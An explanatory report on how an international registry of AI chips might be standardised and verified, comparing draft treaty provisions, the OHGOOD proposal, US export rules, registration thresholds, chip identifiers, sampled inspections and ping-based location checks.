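# Coordinating international standards for AI chip registries, and the role of UN working groups

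## What is an AI chip registry, and does an international one exist?

An AI chip registry is a maintained record of the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Each entry lists the identifier, location and holder of a chip or group of chips. No international registry exists. The idea appears in research papers, draft treaties that no state has signed, and national proposals and bills, such as the US Chip Security Act, which concerns the location of exported chips.

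A chip registry is a nearly standard feature of the AI treaties that researchers have proposed. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found a chip location registry in seven, including a complete draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues. Only three of the eight include export controls on AI chips. The sample probably leans towards registries, since Koopmanschap and Barten chose proposals that specify how to enforce an agreement, and none of the eight comes from a government.

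For now, there is only a rough count by outsiders. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch could trace 15.7 million of these to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch has identified the buildings that house only about 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites. A registry would replace these estimates with entries that somebody has a duty to keep correct.

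### Why count chips

An AI chip performs enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, which make up most of the arithmetic in training a model. Nvidia's H100, which analysts often use as a yardstick, does about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision common in training. In 2024 US officials proposed that companies report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. A single H100 at full speed would take over 3,000 years to perform that many. Ten thousand of them would take a little under four months, and longer in practice, because chips in a real cluster are idle part of the time, waiting for data or for other chips. They also have to exchange results constantly, so developers usually pack them close together and connect them with very fast networks.

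Unlike chips, the data and algorithms used to build a model can be copied for free, so nobody can keep a meaningful inventory of them. *OHGOOD*, a proposal for an international non-profit that would keep a register of AI chips and their owners, gives the example of Common Crawl, a collection of 250 billion web pages that anyone can download. Many important advances in algorithms are in published papers.

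The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, bases its case for hardware on five properties of computing power, or "compute". Compute is necessary, since the amount used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. It is detectable because large clusters occupy buildings and use a lot of electricity (ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts). It is excludable because a supplier can withhold a physical object from a buyer, which is nearly impossible with a published algorithm. It is quantifiable in operations per second, memory or the number of connected devices. It is concentrated because few companies own computing power on this scale and a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

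A registry depends most on compute being quantifiable and concentrated, and both conditions appear to hold for now. It is less certain that compute will remain as necessary for advanced AI, because better algorithms keep lowering the amount that a given capability requires. Koopmanschap and Barten add that methods for training over slow connections let a developer spread the work across smaller sites. Chips still matter despite these trends, but a registry limited to giant clusters would miss more each year.

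The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that excludability is also limited, because a developer who cannot buy chips can rent them in another country. Renting is also ordinary business. *OHGOOD* notes that OpenAI has rented computing power from Microsoft, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. A registry that listed only owners would therefore name the cloud companies but omit some of the developers that treaty members would most want to know about.

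### From the factory to the data centre

An AI chip begins as a design, usually from Nvidia, its smaller rival AMD, or a cloud company such as Google that designs chips for its own use. The designer sends the plans to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that makes almost all advanced processors. TSMC prints the circuits with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The processor then needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of very fast memory chips. Three firms produce it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Joining the memory and processor in one unit requires advanced packaging, which TSMC also dominates. Server makers then mount several of these chips in each machine, and the servers go to data centres, either directly or through distributors and resellers.

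The AI chip supply chain starts with very few fabrication plants and widens towards the end. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think a tracking regime could follow every new chip from fabrication to installation. They argue that, in the worst case, states could also halt production outright. Their analysis sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, which are substantial because the plants belong to private companies in a handful of jurisdictions.

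Registry records would go out of date once chips are spread among many owners, because a server can change hands several times and each buyer knows only the previous seller. The easiest time to register a chip is therefore before it leaves the packaging plant, but this would not by itself cover two groups of chips. Someone would have to declare the millions already in use, and those that Chinese factories make for Chinese buyers would enter an international registry only if China reported them.

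### What a registry does, and what it leaves to other tools

*OHGOOD* describes a registry in which the manufacturer opens an entry when it makes a chip. The buyer and seller update the entry at each sale, cloud companies add a note when they rent the chip out, and the last owner closes the entry when the chip is destroyed, lost or stolen. This kind of registry only keeps records and doesn't forbid anything. It is easy to confuse with three other instruments that serve different purposes.

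When a US company wants to sell a thousand chips to a data centre abroad, export licensing determines whether the sale may go ahead. A government looks at the goods, the destination and the buyer, and grants or refuses permission. The policy behind those decisions can change quickly. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, moved sales of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In November of the same year, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on sales to third-party data centres abroad, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). A licensing file records what an official approved on a certain day. It need not show where the chips are two years later, and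 it doesn't cover chips that never crossed a border.

Once the consignment has arrived, the registry would hold a thousand entries with the data centre's address. Location verification is any method of checking whether the chips are really there, from an inspector with a list of serial numbers to a server that times how quickly a chip replies. It depends largely on a registry for entries to check, and anyone using a registry without it has to take the entries on trust.

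Even an accurate registry entry doesn't show what the chips are computing. They might be forecasting the weather or training a model that an agreement prohibits. Finding out requires monitoring their use through inspectors, power and network measurements, or mechanisms inside the chip, which is much more intrusive for the owner than registration. Koopmanschap and Barten classify the registry as a way to keep new chips from going astray, and workload inspections as a way to make sure known chips are used within the rules. This distinction is useful for governments that distrust each other, because they could agree to count chips long before they agree to let anyone look at what runs on them.

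### Catching smugglers and supporting an agreement

People want registries to catch smuggling and to support agreements between states. Resellers can carry restricted chips to a forbidden buyer through a chain of companies in third countries, and export officials lose track of the chips after the first sale. If every transfer had to be recorded, officials could at least trace a missing batch to its last known holder. An agreement between states might limit the largest training runs, and each side would then need some idea of how much computing power the other has.

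The same database could in principle hold the data for both an anti-smuggling registry and a registry that supports an agreement between rivals, but the membership and rules would have to differ. The members of an anti-smuggling registry are the countries that make chips and those that chips pass through. The country suspected of receiving smuggled chips is left out, and the members have good reason to hide the entries from it, because the entries reveal which routes they are watching. This kind of registry can also ignore chips that never leave their country of origin. A registry for an agreement works only if the rivals belong to it. It has to include the chips in their own data centres, both old and new, and each side, or an inspector both accept, must be able to see enough of the other's entries to be reassured.

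*OHGOOD* proposes a single body whose register would help states check compliance with a future treaty and also support sanctions. Organisations that repeatedly broke the registration rules could lose access to advanced chips worldwide. These aims conflict because a government that expects to be the target of sanctions has little reason to share its data for the treaty. It is hard to see how an agreement between the United States and China could start from such a design.

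### Two American forerunners

National proposals have come closer to law than anything international, and the American ones show how quickly one registry can come to serve both purposes. Before the 2024 US election, Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, evaluated a policy under which manufacturers would register high-end AI chips with the Bureau of Industry and Security and owners would report every transfer. The policy's first aim was better enforcement of export controls against China. Registration looked easy, since Nvidia and AMD together had over 95% of the market and the Bureau would need to deal with only two or three companies.

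Requiring companies to report transfers looked much harder. American law already requires this for certain goods, such as defence articles, but Convergence Analysis found no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale to each other. Washington could try it by stretching the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, and by threatening to cut off anyone who refused. Convergence Analysis expected allies to resist that as American overreach, and judged the Bureau severely underfunded for the work. It said the policy would restrict nothing by itself, but also listed laying the groundwork for caps on particular organisations' computing power as a benefit, which foreign governments would presumably notice.

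The second forerunner got as far as a proposed rule, which the Bureau published in September 2024 under President Biden's executive order on AI (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would have required any American company, and anyone located in the United States, to notify the Bureau each quarter of very large training runs and large computing clusters, including those planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. The executive order called for reports of each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its network ran faster than 300 gigabits per second and its theoretical peak exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. The Bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to cross its thresholds.

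This would have been much less than a registry, because it would have recorded totals for each large cluster rather than individual chips. The companies themselves would have supplied the figures. The Federal Register notice places those figures under a law that bars disclosure unless the President finds that secrecy would harm the national defence, so an American contribution to an international registry would need a different legal basis.

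One response to the draft, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), asked the Bureau to go further. Written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, it recommended a registry of large clusters that would list the individual chips inside them. Chipmakers would report big sales, buyers would report big purchases, and data centres would report the type and number of chips they held. Because the same chip would appear in several independent reports, discrepancies would show. Checks built into the chips themselves would come later. This sequence also makes sense for an international scheme, though Chaudhry was writing about one country with one regulator, where a company that misreports can face a penalty.

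None of this took effect. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The proposed rules under it halted the same day, according to *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, a report by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. However, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) still listed the cluster-reporting rule among those at the final stage in September 2025, and there appears to be no formal notice of withdrawal.

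## What would a common registry standard have to specify?

States that want to share a registry first need a standard that specifies which chips count, what each record contains, how to identify a chip, when to update an entry and who may read it. Two proposals work out most of these rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt work towards AI that far exceeds human ability. Article V would require each member to register its larger groups of chips and keep them in declared buildings open to inspection. The second proposal, *OHGOOD*, is more like a land registry.

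The idea of a list of chip owners predates both proposals. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that AI chips save occasional snapshots of their work, which a developer would later match to a permitted training run. A developer could defeat this by handing over snapshots from only some of its chips, so Shavit added a "chip-owner directory" to let an inspector know how many chips the developer had to account for. *OHGOOD* adopts that directory and sets out procedures for keeping it.

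### Which chips count

No clear boundary separates AI chips from other advanced processors. High-end graphics cards can train models, but people also use them to play games, render films and mine cryptocurrency. Scher and colleagues define AI chips as circuits designed primarily for AI, plus hardware that could be repurposed for it, and leave the exact wording to an annex.

One way to set a threshold is by speed. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Multiplying by bit length keeps the comparison fair, because a chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises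 License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the more lenient review of chip sales to China applies only to chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and also pass a memory bandwidth test.

Officials can use a data sheet to check whether a chip meets a threshold like this, but designers can also build chips that fall below it. Nvidia developed the H800 and H20 to work around American controls on sales to China. A registry that covered only chips above a minimum speed would invite the same behaviour, though designers should have less reason to avoid it, since registration doesn't stop a sale.

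Scher and colleagues get around the problem by adding up the capacity of all the chips in a group that could train or run AI models, so a warehouse full of weaker chips would still exceed the threshold. *OHGOOD* would combine the type of chip, the number bought and what is known about the buyer. It also argues for starting with a broad list, because removing a type of chip from a register is easier than finding chips that nobody recorded. However, a broader list would probably attract fewer members.

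States might disagree about which chips a registry should cover. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told a newspaper that the government plans to make data centres disclose only those chips that are subject to US export controls. That definition is sensible for a country trying to satisfy Washington, but as an international standard it would let the United States change the registry's scope by amending its own regulations. China would probably refuse that, and the United States would have little use for a definition that left out the chips China makes for itself.

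### The smallest holding that must be declared

Under Article V, members must declare any group of chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. The computing limit is 253,184 TPP, or 16 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses a chip's computing power as a multiple of one H100's. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are at the limit and don't have to be declared, but three in the same building do. The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, which matters for newer chips. Nvidia's H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so a group of ten must be declared.

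An owner could divide a cluster to stay below the threshold, so the draft treats chips as one group if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if the chips work together on a task.

Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 H100s mainly because of how long training takes. At half their theoretical speed on 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations, the point at which the draft requires approval and monitoring. They would need two years to reach 10²⁴, above which the draft bans training. Sixteen H100s also cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would not exceed the threshold by accident.

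Small clusters are hard to find, which is a weakness of such a low limit. Scher and colleagues think investigators could find a site with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They accept that a limit of 16 chips will be challenging to enforce, yet say it might have to fall to eight.

The American rule of November 2026 has a much higher threshold. It is set in a new section of the export regulations, 744.24, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives it as more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The opening of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) refers only to "significant volumes of compute", which Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) equates with the same figure. To calculate aggregate TPP, applicants for US export licences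 add up the TPP of each circuit, according to the regulation text on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces trade rules. At 15,824 TPP per H100, 12 million is equivalent to about 758 H100s, close to the figure of about 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The American threshold is therefore about 47 times as high as the draft treaty's, but the two measure different things. Scher and colleagues count the chips in a group, whoever uses them. The Bureau counts the computing power that a data centre supplies to companies with headquarters in China and other restricted countries, so a site with 100,000 H100s and no such customers is below the American threshold. Two other American figures are higher still, but neither is in force. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes one of them,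 an exemption in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Bureau has now rescinded. The other is in the 2024 proposal for reports on large clusters.

| Line | What officials would count | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, Article V | Chips in one place or one network | 253,184 | 16 |
| US rule, November 2026 | Computing power supplied to companies from restricted countries | 12 million | 758 |
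| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (rescinded) | Chips sent to one recipient in a year without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| US reporting proposal, 2024 (never in force) | Peak speed of one networked cluster | about 1.6 billion | about 100,000 |

If a registry used the American number as its limit on holdings, owners of 17 to 758 H100s would be free of a duty that Article V would impose. Their chips would have cost between half a million and about $24 million at 2025 prices. These owners are probably university departments, start-ups, company research groups and small cloud providers, and few of them compete with the largest AI developers. But under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 758 H100s could complete a banned training run of 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the size that US officials in 2024 wanted companies to report, would take the same chips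 more than four years.

The right threshold therefore depends on what the registry is for. A registry that supports a strict limit on training needs a threshold close to 16. One meant to give rivals a rough idea of each other's capacity could start in the hundreds or thousands, which would leave its members far fewer owners to track. Governments would disagree even if they shared a purpose, because a low threshold is hard to enforce in a country with many small owners and few inspectors.

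Countries would also dispute how to group data centers. The Bureau adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as separate sites networked into a single pooled resource. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to keep a running total for each group of customers across such sites. Two countries with the same threshold could still report different numbers of clusters if one of them counted linked sites separately.

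### Telling one chip from another

Each record needs something that ties it to a physical chip. Most manufacturers already give their chips serial numbers, and Article V requires these or other unique identifiers where they exist. Serial numbers cost almost nothing, work for old chips and are easy for an inspector to read, but they are also easy to copy. An owner who had secretly sold a hundred chips could put their serial numbers on a hundred broken ones and leave those in the rack.

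A secret key inside the chip is much harder to fake than a label. At the factory, the manufacturer stores the key in the silicon and gives the registry a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check the chip's signatures, but not to produce them. To test the chip, the registry sends it a fresh random number, called a challenge. The chip signs the number with its secret key, and the registry checks the signature with the public key. A broken chip with a copied label can't produce the signature. A recording of an earlier reply fails too, because the number is different each time.

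A correct reply proves that the chip with the key is working and reachable, but not where it is. *OHGOOD* also concedes that perfect protection against forgery is difficult when an attacker has unlimited physical access. It puts the price of a separate security component at under a dollar, compared with more than $40,000 for an AI chip, but an owner could move a separate component to another device. The key therefore has to be on the same piece of silicon as the processor, so a chip that left the factory without a key can't be given one later.

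Some recent chips, including the H100, have a device key that customers use to confirm that the hardware is genuine. A registry could use the same check if manufacturers supplied the matching public keys. Mechanisms that would let inspectors monitor a chip remotely, even if a state secretly tried to defeat them, are further off. Scher and colleagues consider two to five years of development the most relevant estimate, and think engineers could retrofit existing chips in another one or two years if somebody was already tracking them. The first international registry would have to accept printed numbers for millions of chips, and *OHGOOD* argues that weak identifiers are no reason to delay.

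Manufacturers and governments are likely to resist stronger identifiers for different reasons. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposed the American bill on tracking exported chips because it would mandate on-chip mechanisms that the association called untested and potentially infeasible. A registry key is simpler than a location mechanism, but companies might object to any compulsory design change. Rival governments would worry about who makes the keys. A manufacturer that kept copies could make other devices pass as the registered chips, and its own government might order it to. The United States and China would therefore each have reason to doubt keys made in the other country.

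The standard also has to define what counts as one chip. Nvidia's B200 joins two pieces of silicon in one package, so without a rule, one country could report half as many chips as another for the same machines.

### What goes into a record

Article V calls for the location, type, quantity and identifiers of the chips, and for the connections between them, which show whether the chips could train a large model together. It doesn't call for the owner. *OHGOOD* records owners in detail, including the people who control a shell company, but leaves identifying a chip's data centre as a later improvement. Neither design starts with all three basic facts about a chip: its identity, location and holder. Combining their lists would be fairly simple in principle.

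More than one company can be said to hold a chip. One may own the building and supply the electricity, another may own the servers inside, and a third may rent computing time on them. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Straits Times that such landlords may know little about who ultimately uses the chips, and that most Malaysian operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. A standard would need separate fields for the site operator, the owner and the tenant, and would have to make one of them responsible for the entry. The owner is the natural choice because it knows what it bought and can give an inspector access to the machines.

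Governments are already starting to collect parts of such a record. Applicants to build data centres in Malaysia would have to disclose the operator, the location and the number of graphics processors they bring in, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Malaysia also wants figures on electricity use. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) cites Tom's Hardware's point that power consumption alone is not enough to work out how many chips a site has. The minister had not said whether operators would have to report models and serial numbers. Without those, officials could notice a drop in the total but not trace the missing chips.

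The new American rule includes a more detailed form. Companies that send advanced chips to US-headquartered buyers in five countries, including Malaysia, can avoid a licence if they report each month to the Bureau. According to National Law Review, the reports name the parties to the sale and their ultimate parent companies, the destination, any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. This covers most of a registry record, except serial numbers. But the reports go to Washington, and on 1 December 2026 Johari told Malaysia's parliament that "we do not even know who is importing these chips" and that he had asked the United States for a list, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. A common standard would automatically give the importing country the exporter's record.

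### One thousand chips from factory to scrap

A single batch of chips illustrates the differences between the two designs. Suppose a manufacturer makes 1,000 H100s and a cloud company buys them. Ten fail, and after three years the company sells 974 to a buyer abroad and 16 to a small laboratory.

| Event | *OHGOOD* | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | The manufacturer opens 1,000 entries and pays a deposit on each chip | The coalition's technical body tracks the chips from fabrication onwards |
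| Sale to the cloud company | Buyer and seller confirm the new owner, for example within seven days | The member state gives at least 14 days' notice, and the technical body must approve the transfer |
| Installation | No entry for the data centre at first | The member state adds the site, identifiers and connections to its register |
| Rental to an AI developer | The cloud company records the tenant and the dates | No register entry, but inspectors monitor what the chips are used for |
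| Ten chips fail | The owner reports them as damaged beyond use | The ten still count as working chips |
| Resale of 974 abroad | The new buyer confirms the purchase and receives the remaining deposit payments | Both countries arrange the route and receipt with the technical body, after notice and approval |
| Resale of 16 to the laboratory | The entry may end with a note of the sale and an order number | The 16 leave the register if the laboratory has no others |
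| Scrapping | The last owner closes the entries | Approved destruction under supervision, then a certificate |

A sale is the most vulnerable moment in *OHGOOD*'s scheme. The buyer has to confirm every transfer, because otherwise a smuggler could name an innocent company as the buyer and send the chips elsewhere. Where chips have secret keys, a buyer could also prove possession by having the chips sign a challenge, but a reseller would have to unpack and install every chip to do this, which *OHGOOD* considers unrealistic. A seller and an accomplice could still confirm a false sale, so buyer confirmation mainly protects against mistakes and fraud by one party acting alone.

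Rentals are harder to record because customers can rent chips by the hour. *OHGOOD* suggests that customers let the cloud company file entries on their account, so that the filing can be automated. Short or low-risk rentals might need only a reference number that investigators could follow up later. Article V can leave customers out of the record because inspectors watch what the chips do. If states agreed to a registry but refused such inspections, as seems likely at first, they would have to add customers to the record or accept not knowing who was using the chips.

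The deposit is meant to give owners a reason to keep their entries up to date. *OHGOOD* gives the example of a deposit of 5% of the chip's price, which the registry repays in five yearly instalments to whoever owns the chip at the time. On a $40,000 chip, that is $2,000 in total, or $400 a year. The first owner of the batch would receive three payments on each working chip and later buyers would receive the other two, so the buyers have a reason to report the purchase. An unclaimed payment would alert the registry that a chip had gone missing. However, a smuggler who could charge 5% above the normal price would lose nothing by abandoning the deposit, and the amount at stake shrinks every year. The scheme therefore looks more useful for catching careless owners than for stopping smugglers. Its political advantage is that only the few companies that produce the chips have to cooperate.

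Article V is stricter. Owners need approval to move any chip, and they can't salvage parts from broken ones unless the technical body authorises it. The rule on broken chips closes a loophole, since owners could otherwise report working chips as scrap and sell them. But these rules would require a lot of administration. The 20 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate would make 20,000 batches of 1,000, and each could change hands several times. Companies and their governments would probably accept a duty to report sales much more readily than a duty to ask an international body for permission.

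Another weakness is that once the laboratory's 16 chips leave the register, nobody has to report their next sale, so a patient buyer could collect many such lots. The draft forbids this and requires members to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales. Scher and colleagues considered registering every loose chip but decided against it, partly because they expect few to remain once members have listed all the clusters. *OHGOOD* would require high-risk owners who buy such chips to re-register them, but this relies on the buyers it targets to report honestly.

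### How often to update, and who may look

The draft treaty would give members 120 days to submit their first registers and require updates at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues also describe a staged version in which states would register sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the following 30. Starting with the largest sites would suit inspectors, because these are the easiest to find, but would give a dishonest state more time to hide smaller ones.

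Ninety days is a long time given how fast the hardware is. On the same assumptions as before, a thousand H100s that disappeared the day after an update could perform the 10²⁴ operations of a banned training run in less than 12 days. The quarterly register works only because the draft also requires notice of each transfer and monitoring of the sites. A registry without those requirements would have to record events as they happen, as in *OHGOOD*, which gives seven days for sales and rentals as an example. The American monthly reports, due on the first business day of the next month, fall in between, and exporters will already know how to file them.

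The two designs differ most on access. Under the draft treaty, members send their registers to the technical body, which answers to a council that initially consists of the United States and China. *OHGOOD* sets out four possibilities: each state sees only the chips on its own territory, all member states see everything, approved researchers and organisations can apply for access, or the whole register is public. It recommends starting with full publication, which would let outsiders look for errors and make it harder to hide dangerous uses of chips. It mentions two precedents: the public lists of internet addresses, some of which belong to military networks, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's public database of nuclear reactors.

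Nuclear disclosure is only a limited precedent for a chip registry. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that data-centre locations could be sensitive, but that nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities were. However, a reactor's location reveals much less than a list of every chip in a building, its owner and its tenants. The United States and the Soviet Union also told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. That exchange supports disclosure between governments but not publication, because the site coordinates exchanged under their 1991 arms treaty were covered by a classified agreement, as Scher and colleagues point out.

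States could set different levels of access for different parts of the record. They could publish national totals, show other members the number of chips at each large site, and reserve serial numbers and tenants' identities for inspectors who need them. States would still disagree about who should see what, because governments that suspect smuggling would want to see buyers and tenants, while those hosting foreign data centres would want to protect their customers. Tan recommended that Malaysia first set up a secure and confidential reporting system, so that the authorities could identify the sites affected without exposing commercial secrets.

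## How could states check that the registry is accurate and complete?

Suppose a country declares 100,000 AI chips. Its declaration is correct if each of those chips exists and is at its listed location, and complete if the country has no other chips covered by the standard. Nuclear inspectors draw the same distinction when they account for uranium and plutonium. A government could pass every check on its 100,000 declared chips and still have another 5,000 in a building it never mentioned, because inspectors working from a list check only what is on it. States therefore need one set of tools to check the listed chips and another to search for unlisted ones.

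### Inspecting a sample

Inspectors can test a list by checking a random sample of it. They pick identifiers at random, ask the operator to show them those chips, and count how many are missing. If a share *p* of the declared chips is missing, the chance that *n* random checks find nothing wrong is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1% missing and 300 checks, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. With 0.1% missing, they need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. The sample needed for a 95% chance is roughly three divided by the missing share, whether the list has a hundred thousand entries or ten million.

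A rival, however, cares about how many chips are missing, and a dangerous number can be a tiny share of a long list. The table below assumes a country has declared a million chips. Its last column shows how long the missing chips would take to reach 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's limit on training, if they were H100s and under the same assumptions as before.

| Missing chips | Share of the list | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
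|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 300 | just over a day |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.01% | 30,000 | nearly four months |

This arithmetic works only if inspectors draw the sample from the whole list and the operator can't predict it. If a country has 100 data centres of equal size and all the missing chips came from one of them, inspectors who visit ten sites have a 10% chance of going to the right one, however many chips they check at each. Honest mistakes also complicate the result. If clerks have failed to update 0.5% of the entries, 300 checks will find one or two of these on average, and members would need an agreed way to tell a late update from a diverted chip.

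Baker also proposes requiring data centres and warehouses to keep each chip for a minimum period before sending it on. Otherwise, an operator who can't present a chip could always claim to have shipped it the day before.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how on-site inspections could work for American export controls. The company first sends an inventory with serial numbers and a plan of its racks. Inspectors then compare a random sample with the numbers on file, photograph the equipment and report any discrepancies. They need a record of what should be at the site, which a registry would supply. US export files are a poor substitute because they add up past shipments and don't show what a site has today.

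Serial numbers alone are weak evidence. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of the people who show them round, examine labels for tampering and check that the equipment runs. A powered-on chip that signs a challenge with its secret key would provide stronger proof.

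Inspectors could also work remotely, telling data centre staff where to point a camera as they carry it through the building, although AI-generated video makes this easier to fake than a visit. Another option is a random return request, which gives an owner 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate, though rival states would presumably want a neutral address. An owner would struggle to meet that deadline if the chip were in another country. The disruption should be small, since data centres replace faulty chips anyway. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an American research facility, found that operators replaced about 0.45% of them each year.

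### Measuring distance by timing

Ping-based location verification uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 20 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most about 4,000 km there and back, and the chip is within about 2,000 km of the landmark.

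Shorter reply times put tighter limits on where a chip can be. If a chip replies to a landmark in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is within 500 km and can't be in China. Using several landmarks narrows the area further, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip look more distant, but making it look closer is much harder, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply is weak evidence of where it is.

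Slow replies are common even when nobody is cheating. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York, which might travel 11,050 km through European cities although the direct distance is 7,500 km. Brass and Aarne also consider a stricter test that allows for signals outside fibre. Light in a vacuum covers about 300 km per millisecond, so a 20-millisecond round trip would limit the distance only to 3,000 km. From some experiments with real ping times, they suspect that honest chips would often, perhaps more than half the time, reply too slowly to confirm where they are.

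Location checks need to be precise enough to tell nearby countries apart. Singapore and Kuala Lumpur are about 300 km apart, and Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. The best algorithms have brought the median error below 10 km, but only with a dense, well-placed network of landmarks. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a small test using ordinary internet infrastructure. Measured reply times were compatible with a rented machine's true location and ruled out nine of 11 false locations around the world. The other two were not ruled out, which would matter a good deal if one of them were in a forbidden country.

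Timing a reply also verifies a chip's location only if the reply comes from that chip. An adversary who extracted the chip's secret key could have a different device near the landmark answer instead. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), consider this a real risk when the adversary has physical access, and propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware rather than by a key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

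Chips in a warehouse or on a ship can't respond. A registry could list them as in storage, but an inspector would have to check in person. The method is cheap by comparison. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the landmark network between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year.

Nvidia already has a commercial version, its free Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced it would require "neoclouds" (cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install the software. It covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is about 0.5% of Epoch AI's world total. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery.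 TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the company hasn't disclosed when the requirement will start or exactly how it will verify locations during audits.

### What CSET's comparison found

In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, compared methods for tracking AI chips. Their paper, *Tracking AI Chips*, covers five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, pings, and methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to. The paper judges each category by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

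Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that the other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. Mail-in inspections appear to be much the same as the return requests that Avellar and Grunewald rate as highly effective, so specialists don't yet agree on how hard they are to cheat.

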